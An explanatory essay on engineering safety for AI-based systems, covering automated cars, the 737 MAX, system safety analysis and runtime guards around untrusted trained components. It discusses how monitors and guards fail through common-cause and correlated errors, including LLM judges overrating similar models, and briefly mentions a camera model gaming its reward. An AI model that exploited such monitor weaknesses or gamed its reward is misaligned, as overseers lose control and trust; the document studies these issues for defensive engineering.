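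Complicated system architecture adds more uncertainty. A car's planner might swerve around an obstacle on the assumption that the speed will stay constant, while a separate emergency-braking unit cuts the speed halfway through. The car could then stop across the oncoming lane even though both units worked as designed. The conflict would be the same whether the planner was a neural network or a set of rules. Nolte and colleagues want engineers to distinguish this kind of risk from the risk created by a network's unreadable internals. That leaves datasets and the characteristics of the AI model, the two inner layers of Burton and Herd's framework, as the part specific to AI.

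Both kinds of car also share a measurement problem. Researchers are still looking for good measures of how safely an automated car drives, and they have trouble turning such measures into pass-or-fail criteria for single tests. Nolte and colleagues call these difficulties fully independent of how engineers implement the system. Without such measures and criteria, a performance figure for the detector alone is hard to interpret. If a detector misses a person in one video frame out of a hundred, the misses may be harmless when scattered but lethal when consecutive.

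They direct the argument partly at the safety engineer Philip Koopman's slogan "Machine Learning breaks the Vee", meaning the V-shaped sequence of development stages. Koopman's reasoning, as they report it, is Bayesian: disciplined development gives engineers a strong reason to expect a safe car before testing starts, and the tests then confirm or refute that expectation. Suppose a safe design always passes a certain test campaign and an unsafe one passes one time in five. If the development record justifies 90% confidence beforehand, a pass raises it to about 98%, whereas 50% confidence would rise to about 83%.

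Nolte and colleagues reply that machine learning weakens this starting confidence, but so do wrong assumptions about the street, even when developers wrote every line of code themselves. The remedy in both cases is for developers to record their assumptions about the operating conditions, check them, and correct them for as long as the cars are on the road.

This is why Nolte and colleagues complain that researchers, standards bodies and regulators separate "AI-related" from "non-AI-related" challenges too strictly. A company that separates them may analyse the same street twice, once for the vehicle's hazards and once for the training data, and end up with inconsistent descriptions. Nolte and colleagues recommend a single analysis of the car's behaviour that doesn't assume a particular technology, as the starting point for work on faults, insufficiencies and AI errors. The data team can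 also use the list of things the car must respond to when working out which labels it needs. The paper illustrates the method with a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars.

### What the conclusion claims

Nolte and colleagues conclude that there are "specific risks related to performance insufficiencies of AI-based system components", and that the principles of engineering rigour are "a necessary condition for building safe AI-based systems".

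Nolte and colleagues conclude that specific risks exist, but they don't estimate how large those risks are. They also conclude that a system built without rigour won't be safe. Rigour may still not be enough, because a developer could follow every principle and release a detector that misses people. An engineer who places deep networks in Class III of TR 5469, where nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods, could agree with both conclusions. Nolte and colleagues consider only systems that developers train before release. They set aside systems that keep learning unsupervised in operation, which they regard as an additional category of challenges.

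They also don't conclude that most of the risk is inherited. Their closest claim is that the open context is a major contributor to the difficulty of assurance and the root cause of challenges that affect automated driving in general. They support this by comparing the challenges researchers report for automated driving with those reported for AI. Such a comparison can show that a problem occurs in both kinds of system, but measuring how many people it hurts in either would require accident records or measured failure rates.

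### Swapping the trained component for hand-written code

The argument implies a test for individual risks, although Nolte and colleagues don't state it in this form. If a risk would remain after adequate hand-written code replaced the trained component, it is inherited. The table applies the test to five risks of an automated car.

| Risk | What would happen with adequate hand-written code | Result |
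|---|---|---|
| Nobody specified how the car should respond to a police officer's signals | The programmers would have no requirement to implement | Inherited |
| Heavy rain shortens the range of the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light | The code would receive the same poor readings | Inherited |
| A supervising driver stops watching because the car nearly always copes | The driver would come to trust the code in the same way | Inherited |
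| Retraining to find more crouching people makes the detector miss more cyclists | Programmers could usually add a rule for crouching people and leave the rule for cyclists alone | AI-specific |
| Labellers overlook people in deep shadow | The code would not learn from the bad labels, but testers would still measure it against them | Partly inherited, partly AI-specific |

The mislabelled shadows show that one mistake can create both kinds of risk. Training on the bad labels makes the network miss people in shadow, a harm that would not arise without the network. Testing on them would make any detector that performs poorly in shadow look better than it is, including a hand-coded one.

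A harder problem is deciding what "adequate" means. Suppose a car meets 100 situations in a million kilometres that its developers never listed, and its trained system mishandles 10 of them. The best possible hand-written system mishandles 50, including 7 of the same 10. All 10 of the trained system's errors are AI-specific when compared with perfect code, but only 3 are when compared with the best code people can write, and the trained system also correctly handles 43 situations that the hand-written one would get wrong. The test therefore can't give a percentage of the risk due to AI until somebody chooses the comparison, and that choice largely determines the result.

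For some jobs, such as finding people in camera images, there is hardly any conventional alternative to compare the AI with. Companies can send driverless cars into town traffic largely because of trained perception. Without it, they would keep automated vehicles on rails, in fenced yards or on marked routes, where situations the designers didn't list are much rarer. Using AI therefore brings in the risks of open streets, even if the network plays no part in causing them.

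Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes a related point about general-purpose AI, although he too wants more conventional safety engineering. Systems meant to serve more purposes enter more complex settings, which have their own hazards. This is a good objection to using the test to play down the dangers of AI. A city deciding whether to admit driverless cars should count inherited and AI-specific risks together, because refusing the cars would avoid both.

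The test is still useful for deciding what to fix. Retraining will not extend the range of a lidar or keep a bored supervisor awake, so a company that spends its whole safety budget on the model will not reduce those risks. The test also helps engineers identify which results they can reuse. If the company replaces its network, its analysis of how police officers direct traffic is still valid, but its evidence about the old network's error rate no longer applies. In some cases engineers can run the comparison by putting a rule-based planner and a trained planner behind the same perception system and seeing which hazards disappear. They can also ask whether a lower speed or a fence would control the risk without any need to recognise pedestrians.

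### Accidents in which every part does its job

Engineers traditionally assumed that an accident begins when something fails, so they made parts more reliable and added spares. Leveson, a system safety researcher, told Control, a trade magazine for process-control engineers, that increasingly "accidents are occurring even though nothing failed". These accidents result from the design and the way the components interact. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of slides, calls them component interaction accidents. It gives complexity as their cause and computers and software as an aggravating factor.

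*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a mid-air collision that raised the problem of conflicting instructions to pilots. An automated system advises pilots when another aircraft comes too close, but a controller on the ground may tell them to do something different. If nobody has settled which instruction the pilots must obey, the aircraft can collide even though the warning system, the controller and both crews each do their job. An engineer who examined the warning system by itself would find nothing wrong with it. Safety researchers call safety an emergent property because it depends on how the parts work together in their surroundings, so nobody can establish it by inspecting the parts one by one.

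Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, therefore asks engineers to shift their attention from preventing component failures to enforcing constraints on what the system does. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller may be a program, a person or a combination of the two. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out four things that it needs:

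- a goal, which includes the safety constraints it must enforce
- a way to act on the process it controls
- a way to observe the state of that process
- a model of how the process behaves

According to Leveson, accidents often occur when the controller's model does not match the real process. The mismatch can lead to four kinds of control error: an automated car can fail to brake for the woman crouching in the road, brake hard for a paper bag with a lorry close behind, brake too late, or release the brakes too soon. Using a companion method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers identify such errors before an accident happens and turn each one into a constraint on the system's design or operation.

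Dobbe applies the four conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, using a risk classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The system relied on information it should not have used, and it discriminated by ethnicity and income level. It contained no model of what a false accusation does to a family, and no safeguard limited the damage. Many families ran up large debts, and some lost their homes. Dobbe's definition of AI includes knowledge-based models as well as machine learning, so the analysis doesn't depend on a trained component. Officials with a hand-written scoring sheet, the same information and no working appeal procedure could have done much the same harm.

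Dobbe also takes from Leveson the principle that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews receive live measurements and train for sudden changes. Facial recognition can be reliable and still unsafe, because the more accurately it works, the more useful it is to someone who wants to persecute a group of people. That harm is inherited under the substitution test, since an equally accurate system of any other kind would serve the same purpose. But it is hard to imagine such a system at the same scale without machine learning, so the objection about camera perception applies here too.

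Better components can make a system less safe. Suppose a supervised car meets 1,000 people in its path. Its detector misses 20 of them, and the supervisor is looking away one time in ten, so the car hits two people. Engineers then improve the detector until it misses only 5. The supervisor now sees so few mistakes that he looks away six times in ten, and the car hits three people. These numbers are invented, but Kroll and colleagues cite a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, *Ironies of Automation*, for the finding that people who back up an automated system grow complacent and lose track of the situation.

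In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), in a passage that Dobbe quotes, Leveson traces nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the preceding twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. In *Correctness by Construction*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one participant similarly wrote that no airliner in passenger service had been lost because its software implemented the requirements incorrectly. Another agreed but replied that there could well have been three such losses: a Malaysian Boeing 777 out of Perth in 2005 and two Qantas Airbus A330s in 2008. Luck and piloting skill saved all three. Counting only completed disasters will therefore understate the risk from coding errors.

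The claim also applies poorly to trained components, because it relies on a clear distinction between what the engineers required and what the programmers wrote. A detector's training images serve partly as its specification, and its parameters take the place of handwritten code. When it misses a crouching person, analysts may not be able to tell clearly whether the requirement or the code was at fault.

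### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are the standard example of a software-related disaster without machine learning. The engine fans on the original 737 were 100 centimetres across, and those planned for the MAX were 176, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How the Boeing 737 Max Disaster Looks to a Software Developer*. Engines that large would have scraped the ground under the wing, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, where their thrust tended to push the nose up when the pilots applied power.

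Boeing added a flight-control function, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. People wrote its rules by hand. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, a sensor falsely indicated a steep angle, and MCAS forced the nose down repeatedly until the crews lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

These accidents did involve a failure, so they are not pure cases of disaster without one. But MCAS met its requirements, which allowed one false reading to push the aircraft into a dive. A contributor to *Correctness by Construction* said that in the MAX accidents, aerospace engineers got the system requirements wrong. The engineers then failed to notice the mistake in flight tests or on the "iron bird", a ground rig for testing an aircraft's systems together.

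Kroll and colleagues add the organisational causes. Business pressure led Boeing to suppress many of the safety activities around the new function. The company argued to regulators that the function's success in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. But the function differed in important ways in the MAX, and Boeing did not tell the pilots about the differences. Boeing had used evidence about a part in one system to justify using it in another. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it used a model's benchmark scores to argue that a new medical service was safe.

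MCAS contained no trained component, so the substitution test has nothing to replace and all of the risk was inherited. The case proves that a bad requirement, commercial pressure and poor communication can bring down an airliner in a highly regulated industry. But we can't infer from it how much these causes matter, compared with the model's errors, in a system with a trained component.

### How organisations let known hazards through

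Kroll and colleagues look for the same organisational causes in AI companies. They argue that a system which causes harm is unsafe however well it scores on AUC ("area under the curve"), a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. The paper's title refers to this score and adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*. According to them, many catastrophes that look like freak accidents came from hazards that people inside the organisation already knew about.

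Silicon Valley Bank is one example. Its risk department ran a stress test that showed how vulnerable the bank's bonds were to rising interest rates, then responded by changing core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, sales of bonds at a loss set off the run that destroyed the bank. Industrial accidents follow similar patterns. The Texas City refinery explosion, as Leveson (2026) describes it, involved outdated technology, a blowout drum that was too small, and alarms and level sensors that didn't work. Replacing the sensors would repair one refinery but leave unexplained why it was running in that state.

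Kroll and colleagues describe an AI model that American healthcare providers used to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers trained it to predict each patient's cost, which they treated as a measure of medical need. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated how ill they were. The developers had worried about bias but didn't see that their choice of target produced it. A hand-written formula that ranked patients by expected cost would have the same flaw.

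Large online platforms also offer a precedent for managing such risks. They stay up despite constant change, partly because of a discipline called site reliability engineering. Managers agree in advance on an error budget, the amount of failure they will accept. A target of 99.9% availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once a service has used up its budget, engineers can delay new features until it is stable again. Executives can usually override this rule, but organisations deliberately make that difficult. Kroll and colleagues take this as evidence that AI and software need no exemption from ordinary safety management.

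Khlaaf also wants AI developers to adopt system safety methods, but she disagrees here because she thinks nobody can quantify the novel failures of machine-learning models the way site reliability engineers quantify theirs. Downtime is easy to recognise and count, but a plausible wrong answer may go unnoticed. Any company can still follow the organisational part of the precedent by committing beforehand to delaying a release, but the part that depends on counting failures works only where developers can tell when the model is wrong.

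### Doing what people want and keeping people safe

Khlaaf also argues that AI developers misuse the word "safety". She made the argument in a 2023 paper, which appeared again as a preprint in June 2026. Many AI researchers use "safety" to mean value alignment, which is designing systems whose goals and behaviour match human values. Engineers call what people want from a system a system requirement. Safety engineers begin by asking who could get hurt if the system does exactly what people asked of it.

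Khlaaf illustrates the difference with an automated car that has to change lanes before a turn. The system requirement is to get into the appropriate lane. The safety requirement is not to cross the lane boundary if doing so would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

Suppose the automated car moves over at 10 metres per second in front of a driver travelling at 15. If she brakes at the permitted 2 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 5² / (2 × 2) = 6.25 metres while she slows to the car's speed, and by another 5 metres if she takes a second to react. If the gap is less than about 11 metres, the car meets its system requirement by reaching the right lane but violates the safety requirement.

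Khlaaf argues that systems with well-intentioned specifications still produce hazards that nobody has explored, so somebody has to look for them. This is a persuasive answer to a developer who might say that any sensible statement of human values already includes not hurting people, although it makes the distinction more about method than wording. Both sentences about the lane change are requirements, but engineers get one by asking what the car is for and the other by asking what could go wrong while it does that job.

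The distinction only partly supports the continuity view. If a system harms people while doing what its makers intended, the harm would remain however the system was implemented. But a trained component can also fail to learn what its makers intended, like the camera in TR 5469 that earns its reward by following one person. This failure is specific to AI, and alignment research addresses it directly. So a developer needs both the hazard analysis that Khlaaf asks for and some assurance that the model has learned what its makers intended.

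Dobbe takes the argument further in a response to the *International AI Safety Report*, a January 2025 survey of general-purpose AI by 96 experts. The report defines the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that the same output can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so engineers have to set safety requirements by starting from where the system is used and working down to the model. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that recommends the wrong medicine in a hospital. The nurse gets the blame for missing the mistake, although someone else made checking the chatbot her job.

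Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. This is true of complete safety claims, because a supplier who doesn't know how a model will be used can't list the hazards. Evidence about the model by itself still has value, though. A company that makes brake discs can't promise that every car with those discs will be safe, but car makers need its test results.

### Whether risks can be sorted by component

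Nolte and colleagues want engineers to sort risks by source, but system safety researchers warn against looking for a single source. Dobbe calls the habit of explaining a complicated accident by a single cause "root cause seduction". In March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise her, and the test driver was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency.

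In the invented figures for the supervised car, the car hit two people with the original detector. A perfect detector would have saved both, and so would a supervisor who never looked away. By this reckoning, the detector and the supervision are each responsible for 100% of the deaths. These shares add up to 200%, so the deaths can't be divided between the two causes. For the same reason, we can't conclude that most of the risk is AI-specific or that most of it is inherited, at least where an accident needs both causes.

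Engineers can still separate AI risks from conventional ones if they sort the ways a hazard can arise rather than accidents that have already happened. They can start with a constraint on the whole system, such as "the car must brake for people in its path", and list every way the braking command could be missing. For the crouching woman, the list would include a burnt-out chip, a gap in the requirements, the network's mistake and a supervisor looking at a phone. Each cause needs its own remedy, and only the network's mistake is specific to AI.

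*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) starts with the causal pathways by which any control system can fail. It links them to particular characteristics of AI and turns them into prompts for analysts studying how people lose control of an AI system. System safety analysis can therefore include AI-specific causes without starting from them.

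The approach also has difficulties with open streets. Kroll and colleagues explain that a safety claim in this tradition is meant to rule out losses in every foreseen state of the system and its surroundings. In an open context the unforeseen states are the problem, so analysts face the same uncertainty that Nolte and colleagues describe. Kroll and colleagues also leave open whether STAMP will work for AI or needs changes, since developers specify many AI systems through examples rather than procedures.

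Dobbe warns that it would be naive to expect these strategies to apply straightforwardly to AI, because the flexibility of AI systems and their failure modes make it hard to formulate a good process model. Khlaaf gives a more technical reason, which is that established methods for building confidence in software, such as formal verification and comprehensive testing, assume that engineers can determine what a system does from the way they design it. The design of a machine-learning model determines how it will learn, but not what it will learn. An analyst can include the pedestrian detector in a control diagram and specify what it must never cause the car to do, but she can't tell from the network's design when the detector will cause the car to do it.

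## The case for assuring the system around an untrusted component

If nobody can tell from a network's design when it will make a dangerous mistake, engineers can try to build a system in which the mistake does no harm. They treat the trained component as untrusted and surround it with parts they understand. The most important of these is a guard, which checks the component's output or the state of the system and can override the component.

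Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, distinguish between showing that the model itself is dependable enough for the hazard (safe AI) and showing that the whole system is dependable enough, whatever the model does (safe use of AI). They worry that too much effort goes into safe AI. A model that engineers can assure will often be less capable, so the company loses the performance that made AI attractive. Habli, in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, also starts from what it means "for the use of AI to be safe".

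Winther and Fredriksen use a modern car as an example. Its image analysis can support adaptive cruise control, blind-spot warnings, lane assistance and collision avoidance, but they count only lane assistance and collision avoidance as safety functions. They would let AI handle cruise control, where it makes driving smoother, and build the safety functions conventionally. The car would follow a cable laid under the road surface and brake according to simple rules based on lidar or radar. Laying a cable under every road is unrealistic, but the braking rules illustrate the approach well because they don't depend on classifying the obstacle.

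*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a fuller account of the theory. Engineers who take what the paper calls the dependability perspective give the trained component no credit in the safety argument, while those who take the trustworthiness perspective give it credit for careful training, fine-tuning and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the dependability perspective because testing alone can't demonstrate very low failure rates. Engineers also need to understand how a critical part works, and nobody has that understanding of a large network.

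The dependability perspective is older than machine learning. Engineers developed very similar methods for using bought-in programs and "software of uncertain pedigree" in critical systems. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) approach the problem from the opposite side. They look for ways to extend conventional assurance so that AI-based systems come closer to the integrity of conventional ones.

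### From perception to everything

How much a guard can achieve depends partly on how much of the system is AI. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a continuum from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything".

The self-driving car is near the perception end. It contains much traditional engineering, and its developers can assure most of it in the traditional way. They treat the trained components as black boxes and check them from outside while the car is running.

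Engineers build some systems for a single purpose that AI makes possible, such as planning deliveries. Because they know the purpose, they can list what could go wrong, set a limit on how often each harm may occur and design the system to meet those limits. They can also rule out some hazards entirely. For example, a medical advice service has no need to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons, so its developers can make such requests impossible.

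In the next group, a general-purpose language model performs nearly all of the system's functions, and the rest is a thin wrapper. The model's general fallibility adds to the hazards of the application. Developers tend to build protections into the model, through fine-tuning or written instructions, instead of around it.

The extreme case is an assistant that can do almost any task a person does at a computer, from writing software to answering customers. Correct results are hard to specify for such a range of tasks. Some harm also comes from the model doing a task well, for example when it helps a criminal find a weakness in someone else's software.

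Bloomfield and Rushby observe that as AI makes up more of a system, developers rely more on making the AI itself safe. They think this is backwards because they consider aligning opaque models with human values intractable. They want policymakers to require external monitoring in high-risk applications, and they want AI companies to provide interfaces that let customers attach their own checks.

### Adding AI to a plant that already has a safety function

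Winther and Fredriksen work through two designs for adding AI to an existing industrial process. The first starts with a plant that has a control system to run the process and an independent safety function to stop it when it becomes dangerous. Nuclear power stations have a similar arrangement. Engineers have already assured the safety function, and the control system doesn't set it off unacceptably often. The upgraded plant works like this:

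1. The engineers keep the old control logic and install the AI alongside it, together with a monitor.
2. In every control cycle, the monitor reads the sensors and compares the state of the process with set bounds.
3. If the state is within the bounds, the AI controls the next cycle. If not, the old logic does.
4. If the process becomes dangerous anyway, the safety function stops it, as it did before the upgrade.

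The safety argument hardly changes. The engineers already had to show that the safety function was adequate and that the control system couldn't interfere with it. They now also have to show that the AI and the monitor can't interfere with it, but they don't have to claim anything about the AI's quality.

This is why Winther and Fredriksen call the AI in this design a reliability problem. Suppose the AI drives the process towards a shutdown once every 1,000 hours, or about nine times a year. If the monitor hands control to the old logic in time in nine cases out of ten, the plant shuts down about once a year. A shutdown costs the owner money but hurts nobody, so the monitor needs much less rigorous assurance than the safety function.

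However, reliability and safety are more closely connected than this suggests. A safety function that fails once in 10,000 demands will lead to ten times as many accidents if the process needs it ten times as often. Engineers therefore have to limit the number of demands as well as protect the safety function from interference.

ISO and IEC are more cautious, perhaps for the same reason. Winther and Fredriksen would allow the AI to keep learning while it controls the process, because their safety argument treats it as a black box. Under TR 5469, this AI seems to belong to usage level C, because it affects how often the safety function has to act. That would rule out learning in operation and Class III technology, which may include the deep networks that Winther and Fredriksen most want to use. The stricter rule makes sense until someone can guarantee a maximum number of demands on the safety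 function from a model that keeps changing. An assured monitor might provide that guarantee, but engineers would then need stronger evidence about the monitor than if it were only there to help the owner avoid shutdowns.

### Handing control back to the old logic

The second design is for a plant with no independent safety function, where the control logic itself keeps the process safe. The engineers again add an AI and a monitor, but now nothing stands behind the old logic if it fails. They have to support three claims:

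- The monitor detects when the process has left its bounds and transfers control before the process becomes unsafe.
- The old logic can avoid an unsafe state from the point at which it receives control.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old logic fail.

Years of safe operation show that the old logic can keep a process in its normal range, but they don't necessarily show that it can bring the process back after something else has pushed it close to the limit.

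In a hypothetical chemical reactor that becomes unsafe at 200 °C, the monitor transfers control to the old logic at 180 °C, and cooling takes six minutes to have any effect. If the temperature can rise by at most 2 °C a minute, it peaks at 180 + 6 × 2 = 192 °C and the reactor stays safe. If it can rise by 5 °C a minute, it can reach 210 °C even when the old logic works correctly, so the monitor would have to transfer control below 170 °C. Winther and Fredriksen therefore treat the speed at which a system changes state as the main limit on this design. They suggest supporting the claims about the monitor and the old logic with control barrier functions, a mathematical technique for keeping a system within a safe set of states.

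The reactor also illustrates the objection that a guard takes away some of the benefit of AI. If the faster process would run most efficiently at 175 °C, the guard would still keep the AI from using that temperature, however well the AI could control the process there. Winther and Fredriksen agree that a monitor limits how clever an AI can be. A monitor that checks each command against fixed rules will reject an unusually good command along with the bad ones. They propose monitoring the state of the process instead, as both designs do, so that the AI can act freely until the last moment at which the old logic could still recover. This reduces the loss but does not remove it, and the loss is greatest for fast processes.

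The three claims concern timing, interference between components, and how conventional logic behaves at the edge of its range, not the quality of the AI. These problems are familiar to control engineers. Engineers who don't trust the AI at all therefore depend heavily on conventional rigour, as Nolte and colleagues would expect.

### The arithmetic of containment

The appeal of a guard is that two moderately reliable parts can make a very safe system. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI gives one unsafe command per 1,000 hours and that its guard fails once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, unsafe commands get past the guard at a rate of

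10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour,

or once in ten million hours.

Now suppose that 1% of the unsafe commands arise in conditions that also defeat the guard, such as low sun shining into a camera on which both rely. Let λ be the rate of unsafe commands, *q* the guard's ordinary probability of failure, and β the share of unsafe commands with a cause that also defeats the guard. The rate becomes

λ × [β + (1 − β) × *q*] = 10⁻³ × [0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001] ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour.

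This is about a hundred times worse. In a fleet that runs for five million hours a year, an unsafe command would get through about once every two years if the failures were independent, but about 50 times a year with the common cause.

The formula also shows which improvements are worth making. Making the guard ten times more reliable in ordinary conditions lowers the rate by less than 1%. Retraining the AI to eliminate nine out of ten unsafe commands hardly changes the rate if all the commands that defeat the guard remain. Adding a radar to the guard would help more, because low sun doesn't affect radar.

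Bloomfield and Rushby call it "simplistic" to multiply the two failure rates as if they were independent. They see no feasible way to validate independence at the level a strong safety claim would need, though engineers can gain modest confidence in it and look for signs that it is absent. They also see no strong reason to expect independence, because some situations are difficult for any perception system. Their example is a 2023 accident in San Francisco, in which a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian under a driverless taxi. They doubt any test set would have included such a case.

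### Guards that need AI themselves

A guard can only be as good as its information about the world. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a system's local model, its current picture of its surroundings, from its domain model, which describes how things there behave. In a car, the local model contains the road layout and the positions of other road users, while the domain model includes braking distances and tyre friction. Engineers can write the domain model by hand and use it to check whether a planned manoeuvre is safe. The local model is harder to build by hand, because finding people in camera images usually requires a trained component.

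Some systems avoid this problem. An unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. Conventional navigation equipment can determine its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary, whatever the AI is doing. Engineers can also change the task to make such a guard possible, for example by giving an automated shuttle bus its own track.

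Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a more elaborate guard for an aircraft that taxis with the help of a neural network. The guard has three monitors: one uses inertial sensors, another uses satellite positioning, and the third uses conventional image processing. A selector continually chooses the monitor with the highest confidence estimate, and another program commands the aircraft to proceed normally, slow down or halt. The engineers generate both programs from formal specifications, with proof that they are correct. The method suits airports because the aircraft can carry a database of the runways.

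A car in a town street has no database of pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several ways to guard such a car, and the table summarises the main ones.

| How the car checks the AI's driving | What happens if the main perception system misses a person | Assurance of the whole car, according to Bloomfield and Rushby |
|---|---|---|
| A conventional guard uses the main system's picture of the street | The guard has no record of the person either | None |
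| The guard has its own AI perception and its own picture | The guard may still act, but nobody can show how reliably | None |
| Two AI perception systems contribute to one picture, which a conventional guard uses | The other perception system may fill the gap | Weak |
| A conventional backup uses simple sensors of its own | The backup brakes hard if it detects an obstacle | Possible, if the backup covers enough hazards and its interventions are acceptable |
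| A conventional backup stands behind additional AI-based checks | The AI-based checks may act earlier and more gently, and the backup remains | Possible, with fewer emergency stops |

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore answer the perception objection by combining guards. AI-based checks can make emergency stops less frequent, and the conventional backup supports the safety claim. The AI in a guard can also have an easier task than the main system, which must distinguish a cyclist from a child to predict how each will move. A safety system could treat everything as an unidentified object and keep a generous distance. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that such a simple picture is more trustworthy, but admit that this is hard to demonstrate.

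### How often different detectors miss the same thing

Nobody can prove that two detectors fail independently, so it is valuable to measure how often they fail together. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same street scenes and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects.

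Within 10 metres of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7% of the objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6%. If these misses had been independent, both detectors would have missed the same 2.9% of objects, but they both missed the same 5.2%. For pedestrians at all distances, both detectors missed the same 37.1%, compared with 29.4% if the misses had been independent.

We can't read these figures as the chance of hitting someone, because Cao and colleagues counted a person as missed if a detector marked her position too inaccurately, and many of the objects were far away. The results also depend on which two detectors they chose. But we can still compare them with what independent detectors would achieve. Near the car, adding the camera to the lidar eliminated about two-thirds of the lidar's misses, whereas an independent detector with the camera's miss rate would have eliminated more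 than four-fifths. A second sensor is useful, but multiplying the two miss rates overstates how well the pair performs.

Faults inherited from conventional engineering can also defeat several sensors together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to software that freezes or delays images before the car combines them with other data. Another example is a calibration fault, which shifts the position of one sensor's data relative to another's while each sensor appears healthy. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors.

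Separate teams can make the same mistakes too. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program independently and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times. If their failures had been independent, the expected number was about 115. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

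Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131. But 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed, so the rest must have averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than the average single program. A developer who picks one group will probably get an excellent system but may get one no better than a single program, and can't tell which from the fact that different companies supplied the models.

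The experiment tested conventional programs that AI wrote, so their failure rates don't carry over to a pedestrian detector, which is a trained component. But it shows how a bad specification can act as a common cause of failure. If the guard's developers work from the same incomplete requirements as the detector's, they may overlook crouching people too. Engineers can reduce this risk by deriving the guard's requirements from the hazards, separately from the detector's requirements. They also need to count shared failures and look for their causes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) includes a manual inspection for this purpose, because failures that look different may have the same root cause.

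### One language model checking another

Developers often have one language model check another's answers, since conventional software can't judge most text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of results, covering 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In another set, with more answer options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choice.

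A checker that accepts any answer matching its own will accept mistakes it shares with the component it checks. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

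This is a problem for Bloomfield and Rushby, who ask for AI-based checkers that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". A developer who chooses the most reliable model as a checker may well get one whose mistakes resemble those of the model it checks. The tests used multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for longer answers or current models. A developer can test a particular pair of models by comparing the checker's decisions with human-verified answers.

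### When stopping makes things worse

Many guards work by stopping the machine. Railway signals switch to red when they fail, and a stopped train is usually safe. But an aircraft in flight can't stop, and a driverless car that stops in the wrong place can endanger others. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of incidents, reported by the City of San Francisco, in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services.

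A guard's false alarms can also cause accidents. Suppose a guard brakes needlessly once every 100 hours, and one in 10,000 of these stops causes a rear-end collision. The guard then causes 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour, which is ten times the rate at which unsafe commands got through in the illustration with independent failures.

Emergency braking also covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but did nothing against sideways collisions at junctions. However, a car can do little in the last second besides brake and swerve, so a guard may not need to recognise every kind of accident to choose the right response. Bloomfield and Rushby present this as a possible argument for simple guards, provided developers can show that the guards always choose an appropriate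 response.

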